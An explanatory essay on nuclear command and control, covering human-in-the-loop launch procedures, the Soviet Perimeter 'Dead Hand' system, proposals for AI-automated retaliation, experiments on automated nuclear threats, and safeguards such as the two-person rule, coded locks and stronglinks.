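# Human and automated control of nuclear weapons: who checks the safety checks?

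## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a nuclear launch?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state orders its nuclear weapons into use or holds them back. Nine states have such weapons, and the American arrangements are the best known publicly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that they include 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how the armed services added these systems piece by piece from the 1950s onward, with the last significant upgrade in the 1980s.

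Nuclear forces are meant to deter an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer an unacceptable blow in return. An order to retaliate must therefore reach the forces even during a nuclear war. The same equipment and procedures must prevent a launch at all other times, so designers have built in many checks. A check is any person, device or procedure meant to catch an error or a wrongful act before it takes effect. A "human in the loop" is one such check, a person without whose approval the system cannot act. How much that check is worth depends on where the person comes in the launch process and what the machines have already done by then.

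### From the sensor to the weapon

The political scientist Peter Feaver divides launch decisions into those where the military wakes up the president and those where the president wakes up the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) examines both and finds that American planners built their system around the first kind, in which a surprise attack has begun and missiles are already in the air.

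The sequence begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine, almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations process the satellite data and send it, without any human decision, to three command centres: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Software following fixed rules identifies the launch and the missile's path, then passes the result to human operators for validation, as Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

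People enter the chain at the warning centre. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook, divides the work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors do the surveillance, and correlation joins their data to intelligence from other sources. In the warning step, staff watch automated displays and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether the data are valid. Where possible, they want data from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, a rule called dual phenomenology. The first large human decision comes in the last step, assessment. It rests partly on the judgment of the NORAD commander, who must decide whether to trust the warning data and say whether an attack on North America is in progress.

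Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle the conference that follows. Advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join and, if necessary, the president does too. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably skip the intermediate stages, and the president could hear of the missiles minutes after their launch.

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no law requires him to consult anyone or get anyone's agreement. He can choose from a book of prepared strike plans, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait. No machine takes part in this decision, though everything the president knows about the attack has come through machines. To give an order, he proves his identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit", but the code does not unlock the weapons.

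The Pentagon's command centre then takes about a minute to turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a coded text of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with those on a sealed card from a locked safe. Their task is to confirm that the order is authentic, not to judge whether it is wise, and they have no independent view of the warning that led to it.

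Five crews of two officers each oversee a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The officers enter the plan number, their computers aim the missiles, and at the set time each crew turns its keys together, which counts as one vote. A launch takes two votes, so one crew can't launch the missiles alone, but two crews can even if the other three refuse. The missiles can leave as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order. A submarine launch takes about fifteen minutes and reportedly requires four people. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

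The warhead itself contains another check. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, two independent switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the parts that set off the explosion. The first opens only when a human enters a signal pattern that the weapon cannot store. The second, which is the only check left after launch, opens automatically when the warhead's sensors detect the expected flight path.

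### In the loop, on the loop, fully automated

The usual vocabulary for these divisions of labour comes from the debate over conventional weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only targets that a human operator has selected, while an *autonomous* one, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Human-supervised* systems are autonomous systems whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the definition of an autonomous system nearly word for word (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

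The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) supplied the translation: "in the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to human-supervised. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* applies the same scale to nuclear weapons. The three degrees are these:

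- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves the action.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it.
- **Fully automated:** the system acts with no person able to approve or stop the action.

The difference between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop is clearest when that person is asleep, cut off or dead. If the person doesn't respond, nothing happens in the first case, but the action goes ahead in the second. Nuclear planners have had to take seriously the possibility that a leader is dead, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to deal with it.

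By this standard the United States keeps a human in the loop at launch, even though much of its warning is automated, because the 2012 definition depends on a single decision. Under the directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if machines find, track, identify and rank possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot, as long as a person selects the targets. If the same rule is applied to a nuclear launch, the president's approval satisfies the definition, however much software processes the satellite data before the president is called. The amount of software is growing. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD program called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for its operators.

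American policy requires somewhat more than the definition. In 2022 the government promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to both "informing" and executing the president's decision, and other nuclear states have made looser pledges of human control. But a person who validates an alarm starts with something the software has already classified as a launch, so a country can keep the American promise even if the people in its warning system mostly confirm the software's classifications.

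### Always and never

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. This always/never requirement involves a tradeoff between two errors. One is a launch or detonation that should not happen, caused by an accident, a false alarm or someone acting without authority. The other is a justified launch that fails because the president is dead, communications are down, or a crew doubts a genuine order.

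Feaver named the resulting conflict the "always/never dilemma". Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures which help with "always" create risks for "never", and vice versa. Their main example is pre-delegation. From the Eisenhower administration to the Ford administration, up to seven senior American commanders held advance authority to use nuclear weapons in set conditions, chiefly if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. This was meant to prevent one strike on Washington from paralysing the whole arsenal. But it could work only if such a commander already held everything needed to give a valid order, with no coded lock in the way. Only his integrity would then have stopped him from making an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him.

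Engineers treat reliability, which concerns what must work, and safety, which concerns how things fail, as separate properties with separate measures. Before an American weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. For reliability, the "always" half, the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes Strategic Command's measure, the probability that crews receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon.

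Neither measure covers a launch that the president properly orders because of a false warning. Such a launch would meet the official wording, since the president authorized it and the weapons worked. Knight-Boyle judges the American safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use to be strong, but finds that protection against miscalculation depends on the people involved. "Never" therefore has to include mistaken launches, which are the hardest of the three to design against because every device that handles the president's order is there to carry it out.

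The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that military commands "have been asked to do the impossible". He added that during the Cold War they did the job less well than the public knew, but better than anyone had a right to expect. Milan quotes the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

The short time available makes the conflict acute. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Within that time, the United States must detect and assess the attack, hold the conference, give the order and launch its silo-based missiles if they are to leave before the warheads land. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

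With a fixed amount of evidence, requiring stronger proof before a launch makes a mistaken launch less likely but a launch that comes too late more likely. Better evidence would reduce both risks, but it takes minutes to arrive. Ground radars could identify intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle, and a president under pressure might decide before then on satellite data alone. Waiting for the first detonation would remove nearly all doubt, but it would probably mean losing the silo-based missiles and perhaps the means to command the rest.

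Critics and defenders of prompt launch disagree about how tightly the ten-minute limit constrains a president. Critics cite the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president without the option to launch quickly would have to wait for clearer information. Defenders reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the president can already choose to wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They are right that a president can wait, because bombers can take off early and submarines at sea would probably survive. The ten-minute limit therefore comes partly from a policy choice to keep the option of firing the silo missiles before they are hit. As long as that option exists, somebody has to be ready to use it on incomplete evidence.

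### Who checks the checkers?

A monitor is a check that watches another person or device and reports on it. The regress of monitors is the problem that every monitor seems to need a further monitor, without end. Suppose the owner of a depot worries that the night guard may fall asleep, and hires an inspector to make surprise visits. The inspector might skip the visits, so the owner hires a second inspector to check on the first, but the second is no more certain to do the job than the guard was. The launch chain has the same problem. Operators validate what the software reports, the voice conferences test what the operators see on their displays, and a certifying official vouches for the reliability of people with nuclear duties, but someone must then vouch for the official.

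The problem comes in two forms. In one, monitors break. The guard's alarm bell has a dead battery, and the honest inspector tests it with a faulty meter. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means giving several parts or people the same job so that there is no single point of failure, one part or person whose failure alone defeats the whole system. If two meters each read wrongly one time in a hundred, and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong together one time in ten thousand. A warhead has two stronglinks for this reason, each with a different signal pattern.

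The calculation holds only if the faults are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together, as when two meters come from the same bad batch. Three hundred sensors would offer little protection against an error in the software that combines their readings.

In the other form of the problem, monitors cheat or slack. The inspector's equipment works, but the depot is cold and nothing has ever happened there, so he signs the log at home. The small chances of each inspector failing can no longer be multiplied together, because a second inspector would have the same reason to stay home. The risk now depends on what an inspector gains by skipping the visit and how likely anyone is to find out. The owner may not know which form of the problem he has, since a skipped visit and a test with a bad meter can leave the same entry in the log.

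## Has any state automated the decision, and why would one want to?

An enemy can prevent a nuclear launch by killing the people in the launch chain before they act. Strategists call a first strike on a country's leaders and their communications a decapitation strike. If only those leaders can order retaliation and the strike kills them, nobody would have the authority to fire the surviving missiles. An attacker who expected that result might think it could win a nuclear war, so planners on both sides of the Cold War looked for ways to send a launch order even if those leaders were dead.

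No public document shows that any state has run a fully automated launch system. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West. A retired Russian general has written that the modernised version can work without a final human decision.

### Launching without the leaders

The American remedy, which needs the least machinery, is to delegate launch authority in advance to senior commanders, so that a person still makes the decision, though not the president. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, the main conditions for using this authority were a loss of communications with the national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. He dates such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, about a decade longer than some other accounts do, and presumes that they were still in force when he wrote.

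A commander with the authority to launch still needs a way to get the order to the missile crews. In 1963 the US Air Force introduced the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a rocket that carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that the rocket would have flown over the missile fields at the lower edge of space, broadcasting the launch order to the crews below. The Air Force later mounted the transmitters on Minuteman missiles and retired the system after 1991.

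Somebody had to decide to fire the rocket, and it could only repeat an order that somebody had already given. The automation was in the launch centres, where TWZ infers that equipment would have accepted the code and carried out the launch sequence if the crews were dead. Part of that arrangement survives. Missile crews must answer a prompt from their equipment every six hours. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the equipment begins to listen for a launch command from an airborne command post, but it cannot launch missiles without a valid code from outside.

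### How Perimeter works

The Soviet designers combined delegation with communications rockets and added sensors to determine when the delegation took effect. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, sets out the background in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026). From the early 1970s, Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so they needed command posts and radio channels that would outlast the strike. Perimeter was one of several such channels. It entered service in January 1985 and works in five steps:

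1. The leadership or the general staff activates the system by sending a "preliminary command". This message contains part of the unlock codes and enables the reserve command posts to transmit a launch order. Normally the leadership would send it only after the early-warning system had detected missiles.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
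3. If they register one, the system tests whether it still has a live link to the leadership. While the link holds, the command posts go on waiting for an order from the top.
4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to the duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. On their order, command rockets take off and cross the country for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order. Surviving silo missiles fire on receiving it, without any action by their own crews.

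On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles that the Soviets launched 40 minutes apart to rehearse the last step. According to Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, the first was a command rocket. It relayed the launch order from space to the second, an ordinary SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

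That step removed a check that had worked before. In the 1970s the headquarters of the Soviet rocket forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig reports that only one missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Crews can stop a wrong order if they doubt it, but they have no chance to do so when a silo missile takes its order directly from a command rocket.

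### Did the duty officers decide anything?

Accounts of Perimeter conflict over the fourth step. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". According to the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (2026), Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later clarified that the automatic part began with the command rockets and that people in the bunker made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman, who published a book on the system in 2009, similarly said in a radio interview that TWZ quotes that three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker would have had to decide whether to launch.

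All three men say there were people in the bunker, but they differ over whether those people made a decision or carried out a procedure. A Soviet document helps to settle this. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. He would have had no reason to complain if Perimeter already worked that way. Even under the proposal, the leadership would have switched to automatic mode only when war seemed imminent, and would have told the adversary about the switch. Soviet Perimeter therefore had a human in the loop, because no missiles would have launched unless the officers in the bunker acted.

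Less is certain about the present Russian system. In September 2026 three news organisations reported on a large expansion of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. One of the reports, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), drew on millions of procurement records. Podvig objects to the word "reactivated" because a chronology of the military unit at the site shows that it never stopped operating. The more important evidence comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to work on a new control component. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, a person makes the last decision. In automatic mode, no further human decision is needed once the leadership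 has switched the system on and the programmed conditions are met.

Podvig accepts that the automatic mode exists, but says it already existed in the 1980s and makes less difference than it seems to. If the rule is to launch when a set of conditions is met, he asks, "does it really matter how the key is turned?" An officer who turns a key when he sees a red light does little that a wire from the light to the lock could not do. The officer on duty would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground, with every instrument indicating that his country had just been destroyed. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the American journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

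His uncertainty is some evidence that the officer had a real decision to make and did not just pass on a command. But by the time the officer had to choose, the sensors would have registered nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow would have been lost. Errors are more likely at the start of the process, when somebody reads the early-warning data and sends the preliminary command. Podvig thinks automation is most worrying at that stage, and he sees the same danger in the American assessment of early warning.

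### Could a doomsday machine prevent a war?

Some of the Soviets involved have argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who believes he must fire before the enemy's warheads land has to act on whatever the early-warning system shows him, but he can wait if he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Soviet sources, said that Perimeter existed mainly to restrain Soviet leaders in this way. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

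The reasoning is sound within limits. If the ability to retaliate is sure to survive an attack, leaders have less reason to launch quickly on a warning that may be false, which eases the always/never dilemma. The reasoning also fits the secrecy around the system, which would make little sense if the main purpose had been to frighten Washington. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes the lead Soviet arms negotiator of the time as saying that nobody had ever told him about Perimeter. But Thompson's sources gave a second reason for the secrecy, a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. The claim of restraint comes from men who had worked on Soviet weapons and had reason to present them well. The best-known Soviet false alarm can't be used to test that claim, because it happened in 1983, before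 Perimeter entered service.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two retired American officers, argue that the United States needs a system of its own because the time for decision is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes. They fear that a president could not absorb a warning, choose a response and send an order in that time.

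They first consider three alternatives to automation. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast weapons close to its rivals, so that they faced the same danger and agreed to arms control. They see drawbacks in all three, so they add a fourth option, in which artificial intelligence detects the attack, picks a response from a list the president has approved and directs the forces.

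*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system with a manual and an automatic mode. Soon after taking office, the president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a stored response and authorize the launch itself. The president would switch to automatic mode only in a crisis, and would tell the adversary. Belyakov's memorandum describes almost the same plan.

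However, the two systems would launch on very different evidence. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions on home soil and silence from the leadership. The American version would respond to weapons still in flight, using the kind of sensor data that has produced false warnings before. It would remove the person from the decision when human doubt is most useful for catching such errors.

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against errors by having several algorithms of different design assess the same data, and would call in a human if any of them disagreed. This protects against faults peculiar to one algorithm, but much less against a common-cause failure, such as a misleading signal that causes the same error in all of them or a gap in their training data. No engineer has data from a real nuclear attack, and Lowther and McGiffin conceded in 2019 that software cannot learn nuclear war by repetition,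 as it learned the board game Go.

The analyst Luke O'Brien disputed the premise in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), where he argued that the new Russian weapons barely change the time leaders have to respond. The Avangard, a glider that a missile releases at the edge of the atmosphere, is slower than an ordinary missile warhead over a long flight and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, so it cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in landlocked Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

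O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the data it would receive. Before a crisis, an enemy would feed American sensors false information, and in a war it would destroy many of the sensors and the links between them. He pointed out that a battlefield, unlike a Go board, is not always fully visible. Software has become much better at handling ambiguous material since he wrote in 2019, but deliberate deception remains a problem even for very capable systems, because the enemy can study what they respond to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also makes this objection, and notes that the American defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

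The simplest reply is that a country whose forces can survive an attack does not need to hurry. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort, sealed instructions that a submarine captain opens only if the government has been destroyed. Lowther and McGiffin object that absorbing a first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans. But a faster counterattack would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save those lives only by deterring the attack, and submarines that are certain to survive can do that without a computer giving the order.

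### Throwing away the steering wheel

Another argument for automation concerns the credibility of threats rather than speed. Retaliating after an attack would not bring back the dead, and between two nuclear powers it would invite more destruction, so an attacker might gamble that the victim's leaders would hold back. A threat to use nuclear weapons first to win a lesser dispute is even harder to believe, since carrying it out could be suicidal.

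The economist Thomas Schelling showed how a threat can work even when nobody would choose to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recount his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One cannot plausibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the related game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window will win if the other can still steer.

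An automatic launch system would be a way for leaders to give up their ability to back down. Public threats and putting forces on high alert also make backing down harder, but a person must still choose to fire. The political scientist Dan Reiter observed that a computer, by contrast, "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people respond to such a threat as the theory predicts. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before they collected the data. The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides himself whether to launch. In the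 other, he announces that artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the second also states that the automatic system is switched on.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first two, members of the public each read one version. The second left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, to test whether the effect depended on such strong wording. In the third, Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

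| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO acts | Support for NATO military action | Perceived risk of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
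| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The public found the automated threat more believable in both studies, but it clearly reduced their support for military action only in the first. MPs did not think the automated threat made Russia more likely to fire, but fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they faced a machine that nobody could bargain with, or that they expected voters to forgive them for backing down from such an unprecedented threat.

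Either explanation would account for the result, but the theory describes a different mechanism, in which people back down because they are more convinced that the weapon will be used. The MP study was also small, and support differed by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. The experiments give fair evidence that automation makes a threat more frightening to the public and weaker evidence that it would win a crisis. They also leave out an obstacle that a real leader would face, because respondents did not have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing about the machine.

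A threat of automatic retaliation, if it works, works because nobody can refuse to carry it out, which also makes it dangerous. Suppose a duty officer would refuse to fire one time in five when the sensors report an attack. His reluctance weakens deterrence by giving a real attacker a 20 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, but it also gives everyone a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a war if the sensors are wrong. Replacing him with a circuit removes both chances. An officer who refused only when the alarm was false would not weaken deterrence, but he would need information that the circuit lacked, and an officer sealed in a bunker with the same readings and a dead telephone line has very little of that.

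A state could try to keep both advantages by building in a secret override. The threat would then work only if the enemy never learned of the override, and someone would have to stand by with enough time and information to use it well. Under Belyakov's memorandum and the American proposal, the system would switch to automatic mode only in a crisis, which shortens the time in which a fault could cause a launch. But Blair judged that the risk of an accidental launch clearly rises in a crisis, so the system would lack its last human check when a mistake was most likely.

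## How do procedures and weapon design keep one person or one part from causing a detonation?

To detonate a nuclear weapon without authority, a rogue officer would need help from other people and codes that he does not hold. In a burning bomber, a stray electric current could set off a weapon without either. The American system guards against the officer with procedures and coded locks, and against the fire with warhead parts that fail in a predictable order. Each safeguard ultimately depends on a person doing the job honestly or on a physical fact such as a melting point.

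### Two officers and five crews

The most basic procedure is the two-person rule, which requires at least two people with security clearances to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense requires both to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. The rule depends on both people being awake, paying attention, and not conspiring with each other.

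In a Minuteman launch centre, the two keys are several metres apart so that one person cannot reach both at once. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin considers this distance a weak safeguard. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), he writes that, from what he has read, launch officers worked out for themselves how one person could turn both keys.

The second officer's attention was not guaranteed either. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that crews used to break the rule by sleeping on duty and that the Air Force tolerated it. The Air Force now lets one of the two officers nap if the centre's blast door is shut. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in a single year, two crews deliberately left the door open while an officer slept.

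Even when the two-person rule works, it makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose each official independently has a 0.01 probability of wrongly consenting to a launch and a 0.01 probability of failing to act on a proper order. If both of two officials must act, a wrongful launch requires both to consent wrongly, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a proper order fails if either official fails to act, which has probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If either official can launch alone, the probability of a wrongful launch is 0.0199 and the probability that a proper order fails is 0.0001. If any two of three officials must act, each kind of error requires at least two of them to go wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

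| Who must act | Wrongful launch | Failure to carry out a proper order |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Either of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Any two of five crews, with both officers in each crew acting | 0.0000001 | 0.0000008 |

The last row uses the voting rule of a Minuteman squadron, which guards against one rogue officer and against crews who are dead or refuse to launch. With these invented error rates, the combination brings both kinds of error below one in a million.

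All the figures hold only if people err independently. A forged order good enough to deceive one crew would probably deceive all five. The chance of a wrongful launch would then be close to the chance of such a forgery, however many votes the system required.

A second launch centre also monitors the commands that the first one sends to its missiles, according to Borja and Ramana. In *The myth of the big red button*, officers tell Wiese that a crew can try to block another crew's launch, but that several other crews can override it.

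Accounts differ on what happens if only one crew votes to launch. Wiese's officers say that one crew can't launch by itself. Elliott's student overview, *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), says that a lone vote can still launch a missile after a delay of several hours. Such a delay would give other crews time to object, but would still let a sole surviving crew carry out its orders. In both accounts, the system relies on officers in separate bunkers to judge one another's conduct.

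### What codes can and cannot check

Authentication checks that an order comes from someone who holds the right codes. The crew keep their copy of the codes in a safe that opens only with a key from each officer. The National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply codes to the president and the crews, and the Air Force changes the Minuteman launch codes every year. This requires visiting the missile sites and takes up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

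These procedures assume that the right people have the codes. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Bellovin notes that President Carter's codes once went to the cleaners and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Authentication therefore relies on the people who make, deliver and guard the codes. Authentication also leaves a crew little time to reconsider an order. Blair told the National Park Service that a crew could decode an order, open the safe, and arm, target and fire the missiles within 60 seconds.

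A recipient who checks a code against a stored copy could, in principle, use that copy to forge an order. Digital signatures prevent this by letting someone verify a message without being able to produce a valid one. Bellovin suspects that the National Security Agency invented them in the 1960s to authenticate the codes that arm weapons. A retired chief cryptographer of the agency traced its invention of public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind such signatures, to a 1962 presidential order on weapon locks. But Bellovin found no conclusive evidence for his suspicion, and no sign that the locks use the method.

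In June 1962, President Kennedy signed an order on permissive action links, which are coded locks built into nuclear weapons that prevent arming without a code held elsewhere. The United States had stationed weapons in allied countries and near the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them. Bellovin argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the locks were meant to stop allies or captors from using these weapons and had nothing to do with American missile crews.

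According to Elliott, the first electromechanical versions had four-digit codes and allowed unlimited guesses, so a thief with enough time could try all 10,000 combinations. Later versions have longer codes and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If the code had six digits and the weapon allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

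Designers bury the lock deep in the weapon, under a tamper-resistant skin, to keep a thief from bypassing it. Bellovin quotes one designer as comparing a bypass to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The details are secret, but his sources suggest that the lock interrupts the path that carries electrical energy to the detonators. If so, the lock works because the detonators cannot fire without that energy.

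The lock opens for anyone who has the code, whether a loyal officer or a thief, so it matters who holds the codes. Elliott points out that keeping them all at a single headquarters is unsafe because its destruction could make the whole arsenal useless, but giving them to many junior commanders is also unsafe because it raises the chance that one will misuse or lose them.

The protection also weakens once a war begins. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, American safeguards focus on the time before the president authorizes nuclear use, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

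The United States offered coded-lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. Coded locks require fewer watchers, but people must still guard the codes.

### When equipment fails by itself

Codes and votes restrain people, but a technical fault could also start a launch. Blair quotes a warning in a 1962 manual for Minuteman crews about an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met. One more error or malfunction could then start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair says, the only remedy was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

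A warhead needs its own protection because a fire or crash can damage it even if it is never launched. In the earliest bombs, crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal all the parts together so that weapons would be ready for immediate use (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*). This reduced maintenance but removed the simplest safeguard.

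American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. One of the most serious happened in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two bombs fell, and one bomb's parachute opened as it would have in an attack. The physicist Sidney Drell, who led a congressional panel on weapon safety in 1990, judged that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion.

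Engineers had not planned properly for such accidents. Many assumed that a fire would melt solder and break the circuits, or that a short circuit would make the weapon harmless. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls some of these assumptions "grossly misleading". A short circuit could cause further faults, and charred wiring could carry current to a safety switch. From the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed parts that would respond predictably even in an accident nobody had foreseen.

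Weapon designers put the parts essential to a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The weapon would be useless if no energy could ever get through, so the barrier has mechanical switches called stronglinks. Each lets energy through only after it receives its own distinctive pattern, typically of 24 pulses. Most stronglinks allow only one try, and a single wrong pulse locks the mechanism.

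If an accident produced 24 pulses at random, each equally likely to be long or short, the chance of matching the pattern would be one in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Real accidents can also produce regular signals, so engineers check that nothing in nature resembles each pattern. Bellovin reports that the pattern is unclassified, because the stronglink is meant to protect against accidents, while the permissive action link protects against thieves.

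A fall like the one at Goldsboro might mimic the flight conditions that open one of the two stronglinks, but it would not supply the signal of human intent that opens the other. That signal shows only that someone entered the right pattern, so the intent stronglink relies on the people and locks that control who can enter the pattern. Engineers use different mechanisms for the two stronglinks so that one design flaw is less likely to open both.

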